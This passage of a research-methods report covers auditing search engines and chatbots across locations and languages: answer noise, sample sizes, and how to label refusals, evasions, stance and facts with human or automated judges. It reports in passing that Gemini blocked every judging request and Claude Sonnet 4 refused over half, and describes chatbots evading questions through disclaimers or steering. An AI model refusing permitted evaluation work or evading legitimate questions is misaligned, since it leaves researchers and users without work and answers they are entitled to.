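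Toepfl and colleagues' queries didn't name a country either, yet their results from Russia, Germany and the United States were similar. One possible reason is that a Russian query in Germany has few local pages to match. Paramita and colleagues saw something similar when they ran image searches from Italy. Only 11 per cent of the images came from Italian websites when the queries were in English, compared with 93 per cent when they were in Italian. The effect of location therefore depends on the language of the query, and an audit that tests location in only one language could miss it.

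To test the effect of language, Paramita and colleagues ran 50 sets of queries from Britain. Participants had written the queries in each set in different languages but with the same meaning. The average overlap in images between languages was 0 to 4 per cent, so a German speaker and an English speaker searching for the same thing in the same British town would see almost entirely different images.

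The images differed less than their addresses did. Paramita and colleagues had software label each image with 20 general tags, such as "people" or "street", and compared the tags. The Jaccard index for the tags was 0.63 between countries and 0.35 to 0.40 between languages. By this measure, language still made more difference than location, but results in different languages no longer looked completely different. The tags are crude, since photographs of empty streets in Rome and London could get the same ones, and the two comparisons used different sets of queries. Even so, the results show that the apparent size of an effect can depend heavily on whether the auditor compares addresses or content.

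Countries that share a language may also share search results. In *The different worlds of Google*, von Nordheim, Bettels-Schwabbauer and colleagues (2023) searched for 11 popular conspiracy theories in 12 countries and ten languages. For some of the theories, searches in countries with less press freedom and weaker democracy returned fewer results that debunked the theory. The researchers found no such pattern among countries that share a global language, such as English or Portuguese. People searching in Ghana, for instance, can get pages from much richer English-speaking countries. The sample contains only a few countries of this kind, so the missing pattern is only weak evidence that people searching in a large language get results from the whole language community.

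### Who writes about each country?

Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017), in *Digital hegemonies*, asked who had written the results about each country, whereas the audits above all compare what different searchers receive. They searched different national versions of Google for the names of 188 capital cities and worked out where each result came from. According to Dempsey, in *Digital Hegemony*, they searched in English and in local languages and collected 33,736 web addresses.

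*Digital Hegemonies* (Graham, 2017) reported that the United States supplied more than half of the first page of search results for 61 countries. Only eight African countries had mostly local results. A search for "Accra" on Google's Ghanaian page returned results from six countries, five of them in the Global North. Wealth and internet access didn't fully explain which countries supplied their own results. The best predictor was the strength of a country's publishing industry, which the researchers estimated from its scientific publications.

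An audit that only compared users would miss this kind of imbalance. If searchers in Accra and Berlin received the same page about Accra, the auditor would record no effect of location, even though foreigners had written most of what both searchers read.

Anyone repeating the study would have to change its method. In October 2017, a few months after the study was published, Google announced in *Making search results more local and relevant* (Kao, 2017) that it would choose the national version by the user's location rather than by the web address typed. Opening google.it from London no longer brings up the Italian version, so a researcher who wants it needs to search from a location in Italy.

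### Censorship inside and outside China

In *Meta-information censorship and the creation of the Chinanet Bubble*, Paltemaa, Vuori and colleagues (2020) compared 3,000 image results for politically sensitive keywords from Google and Baidu, China's largest search engine. Baidu works under strict political censorship, but as Toepfl and colleagues recount, it returned "almost identical results" inside and outside China. Language made more difference than location. On both search engines, English queries returned a more ideologically diverse set of photographs than Chinese ones, and fewer pages based in China. The researchers judged only the images, not the pages they came from, so they may have missed differences in the accompanying text.

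Baidu's matching results were still subject to Chinese censorship, which applied to users everywhere. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that most of the eight platforms it tested for *Missing Links* (2023) censored results regardless of the user's location. It discovered more than 60,000 rules that partly or completely censored the results of particular searches. Some queries returned nothing, while others were subject to what Citizen Lab calls soft censorship, returning results only from approved sources such as government websites and state media.

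A search may return nothing because of censorship or because no page matches a long or unusual query. To distinguish the two, Citizen Lab combined the suspect text with a very common word, as in "xi jinping | the", where the vertical bar means "or". Some page must contain "the", so a search that still returns nothing has triggered a censorship rule.

Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) found that, of eight platforms, only Microsoft's Bing limited its censorship to users in mainland China. An audit that ran a censored query from Shanghai and Berlin would therefore find a large effect of location on Bing and perhaps none on Baidu, because Baidu applies the same censorship in both cities. Comparing locations shows only whether a company applies its rules differently in different places. To find out whether the rules exist at all, the auditor needs another comparison,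 such as between two search engines or between a sensitive query and a harmless one.

Results can also change on the way to the user. In 2010, Google stopped censoring its mainland results and moved its servers to Hong Kong, outside the filters that China operates at its border. *The business and politics of search engines* (Jiang, 2014) analyzes 6,320 results collected inside mainland China later that year, the top ten from both Google and Baidu for each of 316 events, and finds complex patterns of filtering. An auditor in Beijing could have seen fewer Google results than one in Hong Kong even if Google had sent both the same page.

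These audits suggest two hypotheses to test on chatbots. Changing the language may alter an answer more than changing the location, and location may matter most where a government or company has made rules for a particular place. The first hypothesis is less certain, because a search engine depends heavily on matching a query's words to pages in the same language, while a language model can use what it learned from English text to answer a question in Russian.

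## How much do chatbot answers vary when nothing is changed?

Hannak and colleagues could measure the noise in Google's results with a single duplicate account, partly because two identical browsers usually got nearly the same page. Two identical runs of a chatbot can differ much more. Asking a question many times averages out the variation from some causes but not from others.

### Why the same question gets different answers

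The random draw of each word is probably the main cause. Companies control how random it is with a setting called temperature. If the model gives the possible next words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then at temperature *T* the software draws word *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / (*p*₁^(1/*T*) + *p*₂^(1/*T*) + …)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest word, and at zero the software always picks it. In the invented example of the Romanian election, "undeclared" had a probability of 50 per cent and "Russian" 30 per cent. If a third word, "unlabelled", has the remaining 20 per cent, changing the temperature has this effect:

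| Temperature | "undeclared" | "Russian" | "unlabelled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |

Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues write in *Stochastic lies* (2024) that chatbots often run at a temperature above zero because predictable answers would be less engaging.

Researchers who use an API can often set the temperature themselves. Setting it to zero removes most of the noise, but it can also hide an effect of location or exaggerate one. Suppose "undeclared" has a probability of 50 per cent in Bucharest and 90 per cent in Warsaw. At temperature zero, both cities always get "undeclared", which hides a large difference. Now suppose "undeclared" has a probability of 41 per cent and "Russian" 40 per cent in Bucharest, and the figures are reversed in Warsaw. At temperature zero, the two cities always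 get different answers, although at a temperature of 1 the difference would be barely noticeable. An audit of what ordinary users see should leave the temperature at the company's setting.

Even at temperature zero, answers can vary because of rounding. A model computes its probabilities by adding up many numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions affects the total. A computer that kept only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left and get 100, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Companies process users' questions in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chips add the numbers. The person in Bucharest may therefore get slightly different probabilities because more people are using the service. Usually this makes no difference, but when two words are almost tied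 for first place, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

A chatbot that searches the web adds the search engine's noise to its own. The model writes the search query, so two runs may send different queries, or one may search and the other not. The web also changes between runs. Unlike random variation, which affects each answer separately, a newly published article can affect every later answer, so even a hundred runs in one day may not show what the chatbot will answer the next.

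A/B tests are harder to deal with. A chatbot company might give each test group a different model, hidden instructions or filters. If it keeps each account in the same group throughout the test, all the runs from that account share that group's setup. Suppose the auditor's Bucharest account is in one group and the Warsaw account is in the other. The difference between the groups will then affect every run, and more runs will only make the auditor more confident of a location effect that doesn't exist. Using several accounts in each place reduces this risk.

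Updates eventually reach everyone, and outsiders often can't tell when. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had this problem in a 2026 trial of how chatbots handle false claims. It couldn't tell which version people were using in apps or online, so it sampled three Gemini models through the API. It reached ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 the same way, without specifying a model. It also reported a later check on the Gemini website, in which the claims "were consistently debunked". The model version, the website's hidden instructions, a web search or the passage of time could each explain why the website did better.

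Auditors can avoid mistaking the effects of updates and news for an effect of location by asking from every place at the same time, as they do with search engines. The answers can still differ by chance, because each run involves a new random draw.

### Evidence from repeated questions

*Stochastic lies* contains one of the clearest early measurements of this variation. In October 2023, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues tested Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, with 28 English questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine. Four people typed every question into every chatbot at around the same time, from the same range of IP addresses at the University of Bern, and started a new conversation for each question. Coders compared the 336 answers with a baseline that experts had agreed on and rated each as true, partially true,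 false or no response.

For each pair of runs, the researchers calculated the share of questions on which the ratings differed, known as Hamming loss. It ranged from 3 per cent between two runs of Perplexity to 53 per cent, or 15 of the 28 questions, between two runs of Bing Chat. Bard denied in one run that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas and called it a realistic possibility in another.

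The largest difference between two chatbots was 60 per cent, or 17 questions. An auditor who ran each chatbot only once could easily have mistaken noise of this size for a difference between companies. Chance alone would produce about as much. Bing Chat's answers fully matched the baseline 56 per cent of the time. Two runs with that accuracy, but with ratings unrelated to the question asked, would differ on 49 to 62 per cent of questions, depending on how the other ratings were distributed.

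But 53 per cent was the worst result among the six possible pairs for one chatbot. Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as fundamentally different interpretations of more than half the questions, because the measure counts a change from "true" to "partially true" as a full disagreement. Some of the differences may also come from the coders, who didn't always agree on accuracy. The researchers tried to rule out personalisation, but acknowledge that they couldn't do so completely.

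Answers varied more for some questions than for others. All three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Nazis rule Ukraine, but when asked how many Russian soldiers had died, they gave figures from 34,000 to 300,000. The experts' baseline was 120,000 to 240,000. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found large differences between questions when it scored ten models on 62 questions with a measure it calls fidelity deviation. The average for a question ranged from 49.2 per cent for one about safety to 89.2 per cent for one that required specialist knowledge. A noise floor measured on one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another, as was the case with different classes of search query.

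A follow-up shows how much a single run can mislead. Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, compared answers from October 2023 with answers from May 2024, using 28 questions on the same subject, also from Bern, and adding Ukrainian and Russian translations. They rated 504 answers, which works out at one for each question, chatbot, language and date. The share of accurate English answers rose for all three companies. *Stochastic lies* gives averages over four runs for the same chatbots in October 2023, which makes it possible to check the starting points:

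| Company | October 2023, one run | October 2023, average of four runs | May 2024, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64% | 73% | 75% |
| Microsoft (Bing Chat, then Copilot) | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Perplexity | 61% | 64% | 96% |

Measured from the four-run averages, Google's improvement shrinks from 11 percentage points to 2, and Microsoft's from 18 to 8. Perplexity's shrinks only from 35 to 32, so its improvement is much harder to attribute to chance. Users would have had little reason to suspect such a large change in Perplexity's answers, because it had kept its name and still used a version of GPT-3.5. Google had openly replaced both its chatbot and the model.

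These products are now obsolete and models have improved a lot, but chatbot answers still vary. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports the first results of a project that asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The charity's staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But in a few cases Full Fact found "clear failures of consistency", and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

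Asking a question every day can uncover rare failures. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 1 per cent of the time, there is about an even chance that it will do so at least once in 70 days. But if an auditor asks once a day and the answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the auditor can't tell whether the product changed overnight or Sunday's answer was wrong by chance. Twenty runs on each day would help distinguish the two. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency more broadly than a noise floor, as giving "materially the same answer" over time "and when asked in different ways". A chatbot that always gave the same answer to the same wording could still fail that test if its answer changed when the question was reworded.

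*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how inconsistent the newest models are. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent (range 80.5 to 92.4) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

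Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a model has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right each time, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent. An error rate that looks negligible on one try becomes noticeable when someone asks repeatedly, or when many people ask once.

An audit of political questions needs its own measurement of noise, on the questions it will use, because the 85.8 per cent doesn't estimate how often an answer about politics would stay the same. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so it overrepresents questions that models get wrong. Their stricter score also requires success on the variants, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Most importantly, the exam measures only whether an answer is correct, and two correct answers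 about politics can still differ in emphasis.

### Why one duplicate is not enough

An audit of chatbots can miss even a large effect of location if it measures that noise with a single duplicate, as the search audits did.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain question 30 per cent of the time in country A and 50 per cent of the time in country B. Most people would consider that a substantial difference. Now compare pairs of runs and count how often one is a refusal and the other is not:

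| Pair of runs | Chance that they disagree |
|---|---|
| Both from A | 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Both from B | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| One from each | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

Pairs from the same country disagree 46 per cent of the time on average, and pairs from different countries disagree 50 per cent of the time. The 20-point difference in refusals has become a 4-point difference in disagreement. In general, if the refusal rates are *a* and *b*, the excess is

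[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)] − [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] = (*a* − *b*)²

The first bracket is the disagreement between countries and the second is the average disagreement within them. Squaring shrinks small differences, so a 10-point difference in refusal rates would add only 1 point to the disagreement.

The result also depends on the country in which the auditor runs the duplicate. A duplicate in A gives a noise floor of 0.42 and an apparent effect of 0.08. A duplicate in B gives a floor of 0.50 and an apparent effect of zero, however many times the auditor repeats the comparison. Jung and colleagues' rule, which takes the floor from the less consistent place, would also give zero if the auditor applied it to these long-run rates.

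With just three runs, the evidence is weaker still. If the two runs from A agree and the run from B differs from both, the difference looks like an effect of location. That pattern occurs 29 per cent of the time at these refusal rates, but it would still occur 21 per cent of the time if the chatbot refused 30 per cent of the time in both countries.

Comparing refusal rates instead of pairs of answers solves this problem. The auditor asks the question many times in each country, counts the refusals and subtracts one rate from the other. With 46 runs in each country, the standard error of the difference, which is how far it typically strays by chance, is 0.10. The true difference of 0.20 is twice that, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. Reaching the same threshold with separate pairs would take about 1,240 pairs from different countries and another 1,240 from the same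 country, or nearly 5,000 runs instead of 92. Reusing each run in many pairs would recover much of the lost information, but the amount of disagreement still wouldn't show which country gets more refusals.

The same problem affects answers that fall into more than two categories. The excess disagreement is then half the sum of the squared differences between the two cities' rates for each category. Suppose 50 per cent of answers in Bucharest lead with campaign money, 30 per cent with Russia and 20 per cent with something else, while in Warsaw the first two figures are reversed. Two answers from different cities would lead with different subjects 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for two answers from the same city. An auditor who read one answer from each city would learn almost nothing about a shift that affects a fifth of all answers.

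Pairs work well when the chatbot is nearly deterministic. If a filter always blocks a question in one country and never in the other, then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the two answers in a pair disagree exactly when they come from different countries. The election filter that Stanusch and colleagues found in Copilot seemed to be of this consistent kind, so a design borrowed from search-engine audits could have detected it if Microsoft had applied the filter only in certain countries.

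### How many questions and how many runs?

A rate for one question shows only how location affects that question. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a whole category, such as election questions, needs to test many of them, because the effect of location may vary between questions. For example, the chatbot might refuse a question about a party leader more often in Warsaw and a question about polling stations more often in Bucharest.

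Suppose the auditor asks *Q* questions *R* times each in both places and calculates the average difference in refusal rates. Two kinds of variation make that average uncertain. The run variance is how much the result for one question varies between identical runs. The question-by-location variance is how much a question's refusal rate in one place departs from what the question's general level and the place's average effect would predict. Averaging *R* runs divides the run variance by *R*, but it doesn't reduce the question-by-location variance, which is the same in every run. Subtracting one place from the other doubles the total, since both places contribute, and averaging over *Q* questions divides it by *Q*:

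Variance of the average difference = (2/*Q*) × (question-by-location variance + run variance/*R*)

Some questions attract more refusals everywhere, but that doesn't appear in the formula because both places get the same questions and it cancels out.

As an illustration, take 100 questions, a question-by-location variance of 0.02 and a run variance of 0.12. The first number means that the effect of location on a typical question is about 20 percentage points above or below the average effect. The second is the run variance of a question that the chatbot refuses about 14 per cent of the time. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

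| Runs per question in each place | Standard error | Difference that is twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 0.030 | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 0.023 | 4.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 4.0 points |

Going from one run to five nearly halves the standard error. Twenty runs are four times as many as five but reduce it by less than a quarter more. No number of runs can bring it below 0.020, because even an auditor who knew the exact refusal rates for these 100 questions would still have only 100 examples of how location affects a question.

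That limit applies only to conclusions about questions beyond the list. If a regulator cared only about these 100 questions, such as the official questions in a voter guide, the question-by-location variance would no longer count as uncertainty. With 20 runs each, the standard error would fall to 0.011.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Twenty runs from an account in one A/B test group, or twenty that all retrieve the same misleading article, contain less information than twenty independent runs. Auditors can partly correct for this by spreading their runs over several accounts and days, while still asking from both places at the same time.

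If the number of runs is the only constraint, the auditor should use more questions rather than more repetitions. Suppose the budget allows 500 runs in each country. With the same variances, 25 questions asked 20 times give a standard error of 0.046, 100 questions asked five times give 0.030, and 500 questions asked once give 0.024. Even when each question is asked only once, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty from how much the difference between countries varies across the 500 questions.

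However, a single run per question can't show which questions the chatbot treats differently. Sending a question again also costs very little compared with preparing it, because someone has to write it, check it and, in an audit of several languages, translate it. If preparing a question costs as much as 20 runs, the formula gives the most precise result for the money at about eight runs per question in each place.

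## What can be compared when the output is prose?

To compare chatbot answers, an auditor has to pick a property, label every answer for it and compare how often it occurs in each place. For example, counting refusals in Bucharest and Warsaw requires deciding which answers are refusals. Search audits could mostly avoid such decisions by comparing the URLs of results. Comparing the wording of chatbot answers doesn't avoid them, because two answers can share nearly every word and say opposite things, as when one calls a ruling "lawful" and the other "unlawful".

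### Six properties of an answer

Refusal is the easiest property to label. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study that queried models from twelve countries, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if the model declines outright or returns nothing. Three language models labelled each of about 700,000 replies, and the majority label was used. The three labelled similar shares of replies as refusals, between 7 and 10 per cent on average. But a refusal count misses everything a chatbot does short of declining, so if a company replaced its refusals with polite evasions, its chatbot would seem more open.

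Soft moderation covers those evasions. Lipphardt and colleagues include replies that answer a different question, bury the information under disclaimers, leave out sensitive details, mislead the user or steer towards a safer topic. They distinguish ten types, including medical referrals, ethical objections and misinformation. A single rate for all ten counts a helpline number the same as a false statement. The rater also has to judge how full an answer the question deserved, because a short reply isn't necessarily evasive.

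Factual correctness shows whether the user has been misled, provided that experts can agree on a baseline, but it misses slant. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. The chatbots repeated the claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. NewsGuard also found that the Mandarin answers more often echoed Chinese propaganda without saying anything provably false. Error rates also depend on what the rater checks. In the twelve-location study, a judge from OpenAI checked an average of 2.6 claims in each reply by Claude 3.5 Haiku, while a judge from Google checked 0.34.

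Comparing stance can reveal slant in an answer that contains no errors. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) described government measures that restrict a right and scored each model's answer from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). A careful weighing of both sides and an empty reply can both score 3. Averaging the scores hides further differences, because a model whose answers are split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one whose answers all score 3.

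To measure which facts an answer includes, the auditor writes a checklist in advance and marks the facts each answer mentions. This reduces each answer to a list, so the auditor can use the Jaccard index again. The checklist captures omissions, which the other measures can miss, but not emphasis, because a fact counts the same wherever it appears in the answer. It also misses any fact that wasn't listed in advance.

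Cited sources are the part of a chatbot's answer most like search results. Auditors can compare their URLs with the same overlap measures, although the Jaccard index is undefined (0/0) if neither answer cites anything. They can also look the sources up in a database of state-controlled media. But a citation doesn't show that the answer relies on the cited page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

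### Two invented answers

Here are two invented answers to the question "Why did Romania's Constitutional Court annul the 2024 presidential election?" Suppose both cite the same two pages.

> Answer A (invented): The court annulled the election on 6 December 2024. It found that one candidate's online promotion lacked the labels that electoral law requires, and that he had declared no campaign spending. Critics note that the court had declined to annul the first round only four days earlier.

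> Answer B (invented): This is a sensitive subject, so please consult official sources. The court annulled the election on 6 December 2024 because of irregularities in the campaign. The decision protected Romania's democracy at a dangerous moment.

The checklist has five facts: the date, the missing labels, the misuse of social media algorithms, the campaign that supposedly cost nothing, and the court's decision four days earlier.

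| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | No | No |
| Soft moderation | No | Depends on the rater | Unclear |
| Factual errors | None | None | No |
| Stance on the ruling | Mildly critical | Approving | Yes |
| Facts from the checklist | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Cited pages | Two | The same two | No |

An audit that counted refusals, errors and links would find these answers identical, but the second leaves out what the irregularities were and that anyone objected to the ruling. Their Jaccard index is 1 for the cited pages but 0.25 for the facts, because only one of the four facts mentioned appears in both answers.

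Using all six measures makes auditors more likely to find a difference by chance. Even if two cities got exactly the same kinds of answers, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore choose their main measure before they collect any answers.

### How far do raters agree?

Most of these labels require judgement, and people don't always agree. Samway and colleagues had two graduate students score 100 answers on the five-point scale. The students gave the same score 56 per cent of the time and came within one point of each other 95 per cent of the time.

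Such percentages are hard to interpret because two raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students' kappa was 0.43, which researchers usually call moderate. The automated judge, GPT-4.1, matched one student's score on 80 per cent of answers and the other's on 62 per cent. It agreed with each student more than they agreed with each other.

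Automated judges did worse in Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, who sent 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the API and the web interface. People and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, then decided whether each pair of answers was similar and which answer was more moderated. The kappas between people and machines ranged from 0.04 to 0.30, which counts as slight to fair:

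| Judgement | People and GPT-4o | People and Claude | GPT-4o and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, similarity | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Gemini, moderation | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, similarity | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| ChatGPT, moderation | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

In the first row, the people and GPT-4o agreed on 80 per cent of pairs. A kappa of 0.30 implies that they would have agreed on about 71 per cent by chance, because both chose one particular label for most pairs.

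The two language models agreed with each other more than with people in every row, so agreement between two automated judges is weak evidence that either is right. The human labels aren't a firm standard either, because the raters were two of the study's own researchers, who worked together, and we don't know how often they would have agreed independently. In the cases where raters disagreed most, 54 per cent of the disputes were about answers that combined real information with cautions, which one rater saw as moderation and another as sensible context.

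Some models refuse to act as judges. Gemini blocked every request to judge moderation in the interface study, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than half of the requests when Samway and colleagues first tried it as a judge. If a judge refuses more often on some subjects than on others, the remaining labels are no longer a fair sample.

### How a judge can create or hide a difference

Low agreement matters more in the interface study because the raters didn't all find the same difference between two groups. The table shows the percentage of answers that each rater labeled as moderated. The last rater is DeBERTa, a smaller language model that the researchers trained to detect moderation.

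| Rater | Gemini, API | Gemini, web | Gap | ChatGPT, API | ChatGPT, web | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 57 | +2 | 58 | 60 | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 84 | +9 | 69 | 74 | +5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 81 | +36 | 13 | 86 | +73 |
| DeBERTa | 89 | 78 | −11 | 26 | 86 | +60 |

The answers are the same in every row. If the columns were two countries instead of two interfaces, one audit could find almost no difference and another a very large one, only because they used different judges.

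The twelve-location study had a similar problem. The same DeBERTa classifier labelled 53.9 per cent of replies as soft moderation, while the language models from Google and OpenAI labelled 15.7 and 16.7 per cent that way. In one disputed case, Gemini responded to the statement that gay people are a burden to society by saying that it strongly disagreed and that all people deserve respect. DeBERTa labelled this reply as moderated, but the language models didn't. Lipphardt and colleagues agree with DeBERTa's label because the user wanted agreement rather than a debate and Gemini wouldn't engage on those terms. But Gemini addressed the statement directly rather than evading it. Under the researchers' definition, a chatbot could avoid the label here only by giving a less honest or more hateful reply.

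The classifier's training may explain some of the gap. The researchers trained it on replies to 102 provocative prompts and 102 harmless ones, such as a remark about the weather, and apparently treated the replies to the provocative prompts as moderated. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising sensitive subjects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier flagged only 13 per cent of replies from WizardLM, a model without safeguards that received the same kinds of prompts. Two people checked more than 12,000 of the labels and judged 91 per cent of DeBERTa's accurate. This supports the claim that the classifier follows the researchers' definition, but doesn't show that the definition is right.

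To see how the choice could affect a comparison of countries, suppose that a lenient judge flags only evasive answers, while a strict one also flags answers that respond to the question but add objections or cautions. These invented figures give both judges roughly the averages in the study, 16 and 54 per cent:

| | Evasive answers | Cautious but responsive answers | Lenient judge reports | Strict judge reports |
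|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, country A | 12% | 42% | 12% | 54% |
| First case, country B | 20% | 34% | 20% | 54% |
| Second case, country A | 16% | 28% | 16% | 44% |
| Second case, country B | 16% | 48% | 16% | 64% |

In the first case, the strict judge's results don't show a real difference in evasion. In the second, they show a 20-point difference that is absent from the lenient judge's results. Both judges are correct under their own definitions, so the auditor needs to publish the definition used, and preferably separate rates for evasion and caution.

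Judges also make plain mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe them with two numbers. For a judge that looks for evasive answers, sensitivity is the share of evasive answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports is then

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

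If the judge is equally accurate in both places, its mistakes only shrink the measured difference. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a true gap of 20 points appears as 17. Unequal accuracy is more dangerous because it can reverse the difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example that compares two versions of a system, using a judge with these values. The new version's true success rate is 2 points higher, but if the judge is 3 points less sensitive to its successes, it appears 0.25 points worse. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the judge makes the same kind of mistake every time.

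### Questions and answers in several languages

An audit across several languages has to start with equivalent questions. Samway and colleagues translated their scenarios by machine and checked the results by translating them back into English. On a measure of similarity in meaning where identical texts score 1, the scenarios averaged 0.94 for Romanian, 0.95 for Chinese and 0.81 for Zulu. One Russian scenario scored only 0.14.

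Translating back can also hide an error. One of their published scenarios describes a hurricane that has left much of a country without power, meaning electricity. The Chinese version uses a word for political power, and the Romanian version uses one that normally means strength or authority. Both would come back into English as "power". In a study of how far a government may go in an emergency, a country without authority is a different scenario from one without electricity. Native speakers are more likely to notice such an error. In the twelve-location study, 12 native speakers checked the translated prompts and made only minor edits.

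The judge may also be less accurate in some languages than in others. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in Perspective API, an older Google service that scores text for toxicity. It gave German texts consistently higher scores than texts in other languages, even when the texts were random Wikipedia summaries. An auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that chatbots are more toxic in German.

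The evidence on language models as judges is mixed. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave them the same content in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3 between the verdicts, with the worst consistency in languages with little training text. The figure may exaggerate the problem because all the answers were correct. A good judge would approve nearly all of them, and kappa can then be low even when raters usually agree.

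*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, is more encouraging. It compared the average score of three automated judges with that of three people. The correlation was 0.78 for low-resource languages, about the same as for the others. But correlation only shows whether judges and people rank answers similarly. The automated judges' average score matched the people's in low-resource languages but was about 0.3 points lower in the rest. Auditors comparing languages could mistake that gap for a difference in the answers.

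Few researchers check for such offsets. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automated judges in several languages or in low-resource languages. Twenty-three compared the judge's ratings with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English. One paper, for example, built a judge for five languages but tested it against human ratings only in English.

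Suppose a chatbot evades 30 per cent of questions in both English and Romanian. The judge catches 90 per cent of the evasions in English but 70 per cent in Romanian, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other answers in both. It will report 30.5 per cent for English and 24.5 per cent for Romanian, a 6-point difference that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues correct for this by turning the formula around:

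true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When the auditor corrects for the judge's accuracy in each language, both rates are 30 per cent. If the auditor measures that accuracy only in English and applies it to both languages, the corrected rate for Romanian is 23 per cent, and the false difference grows to 7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. On a set of biology questions, automated judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than another's, and applying the same correction to both models ranked the one that had done worse higher, with high confidence.

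People therefore have to label a sample in every language. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating a rate to within roughly 5 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, even if the judge labels an unlimited number. Ten languages would require about 2,000.

The auditor could instead translate every answer into English before rating it, so that the judge works in only one language. But translation may change an answer's tone or remove a hedge, and its quality varies between languages. Samway and colleagues used this method and tested it by having a judge score both the originals and the translations. The results were similar for most languages. In Zulu, the translated answers seemed more favourable to restrictions on rights than the originals, and more of them got extreme scores. The test used a different judge, Gemma 3, from the main study, so it offers only indirect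 support for the published scores. It also shows only whether the two methods agree, and they could both be wrong. For a language like Zulu, native speakers should rate at least a sample of the original answers.

Whichever method auditors choose, they should have the judge score each answer separately rather than compare answers across languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) asked language models to choose between an English answer and one in another language, and found that the models' accuracy depended strongly on the other language's region.

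### One test for chatbots and search engines

A rubric can also make chatbots comparable with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access, and collected the AI summaries that three of the search engines displayed.

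For each chatbot answer and AI summary, NPR checked whether the opening corrected the false claim, whether the body accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether the conclusion was right. NPR classed an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and muddled otherwise. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically.

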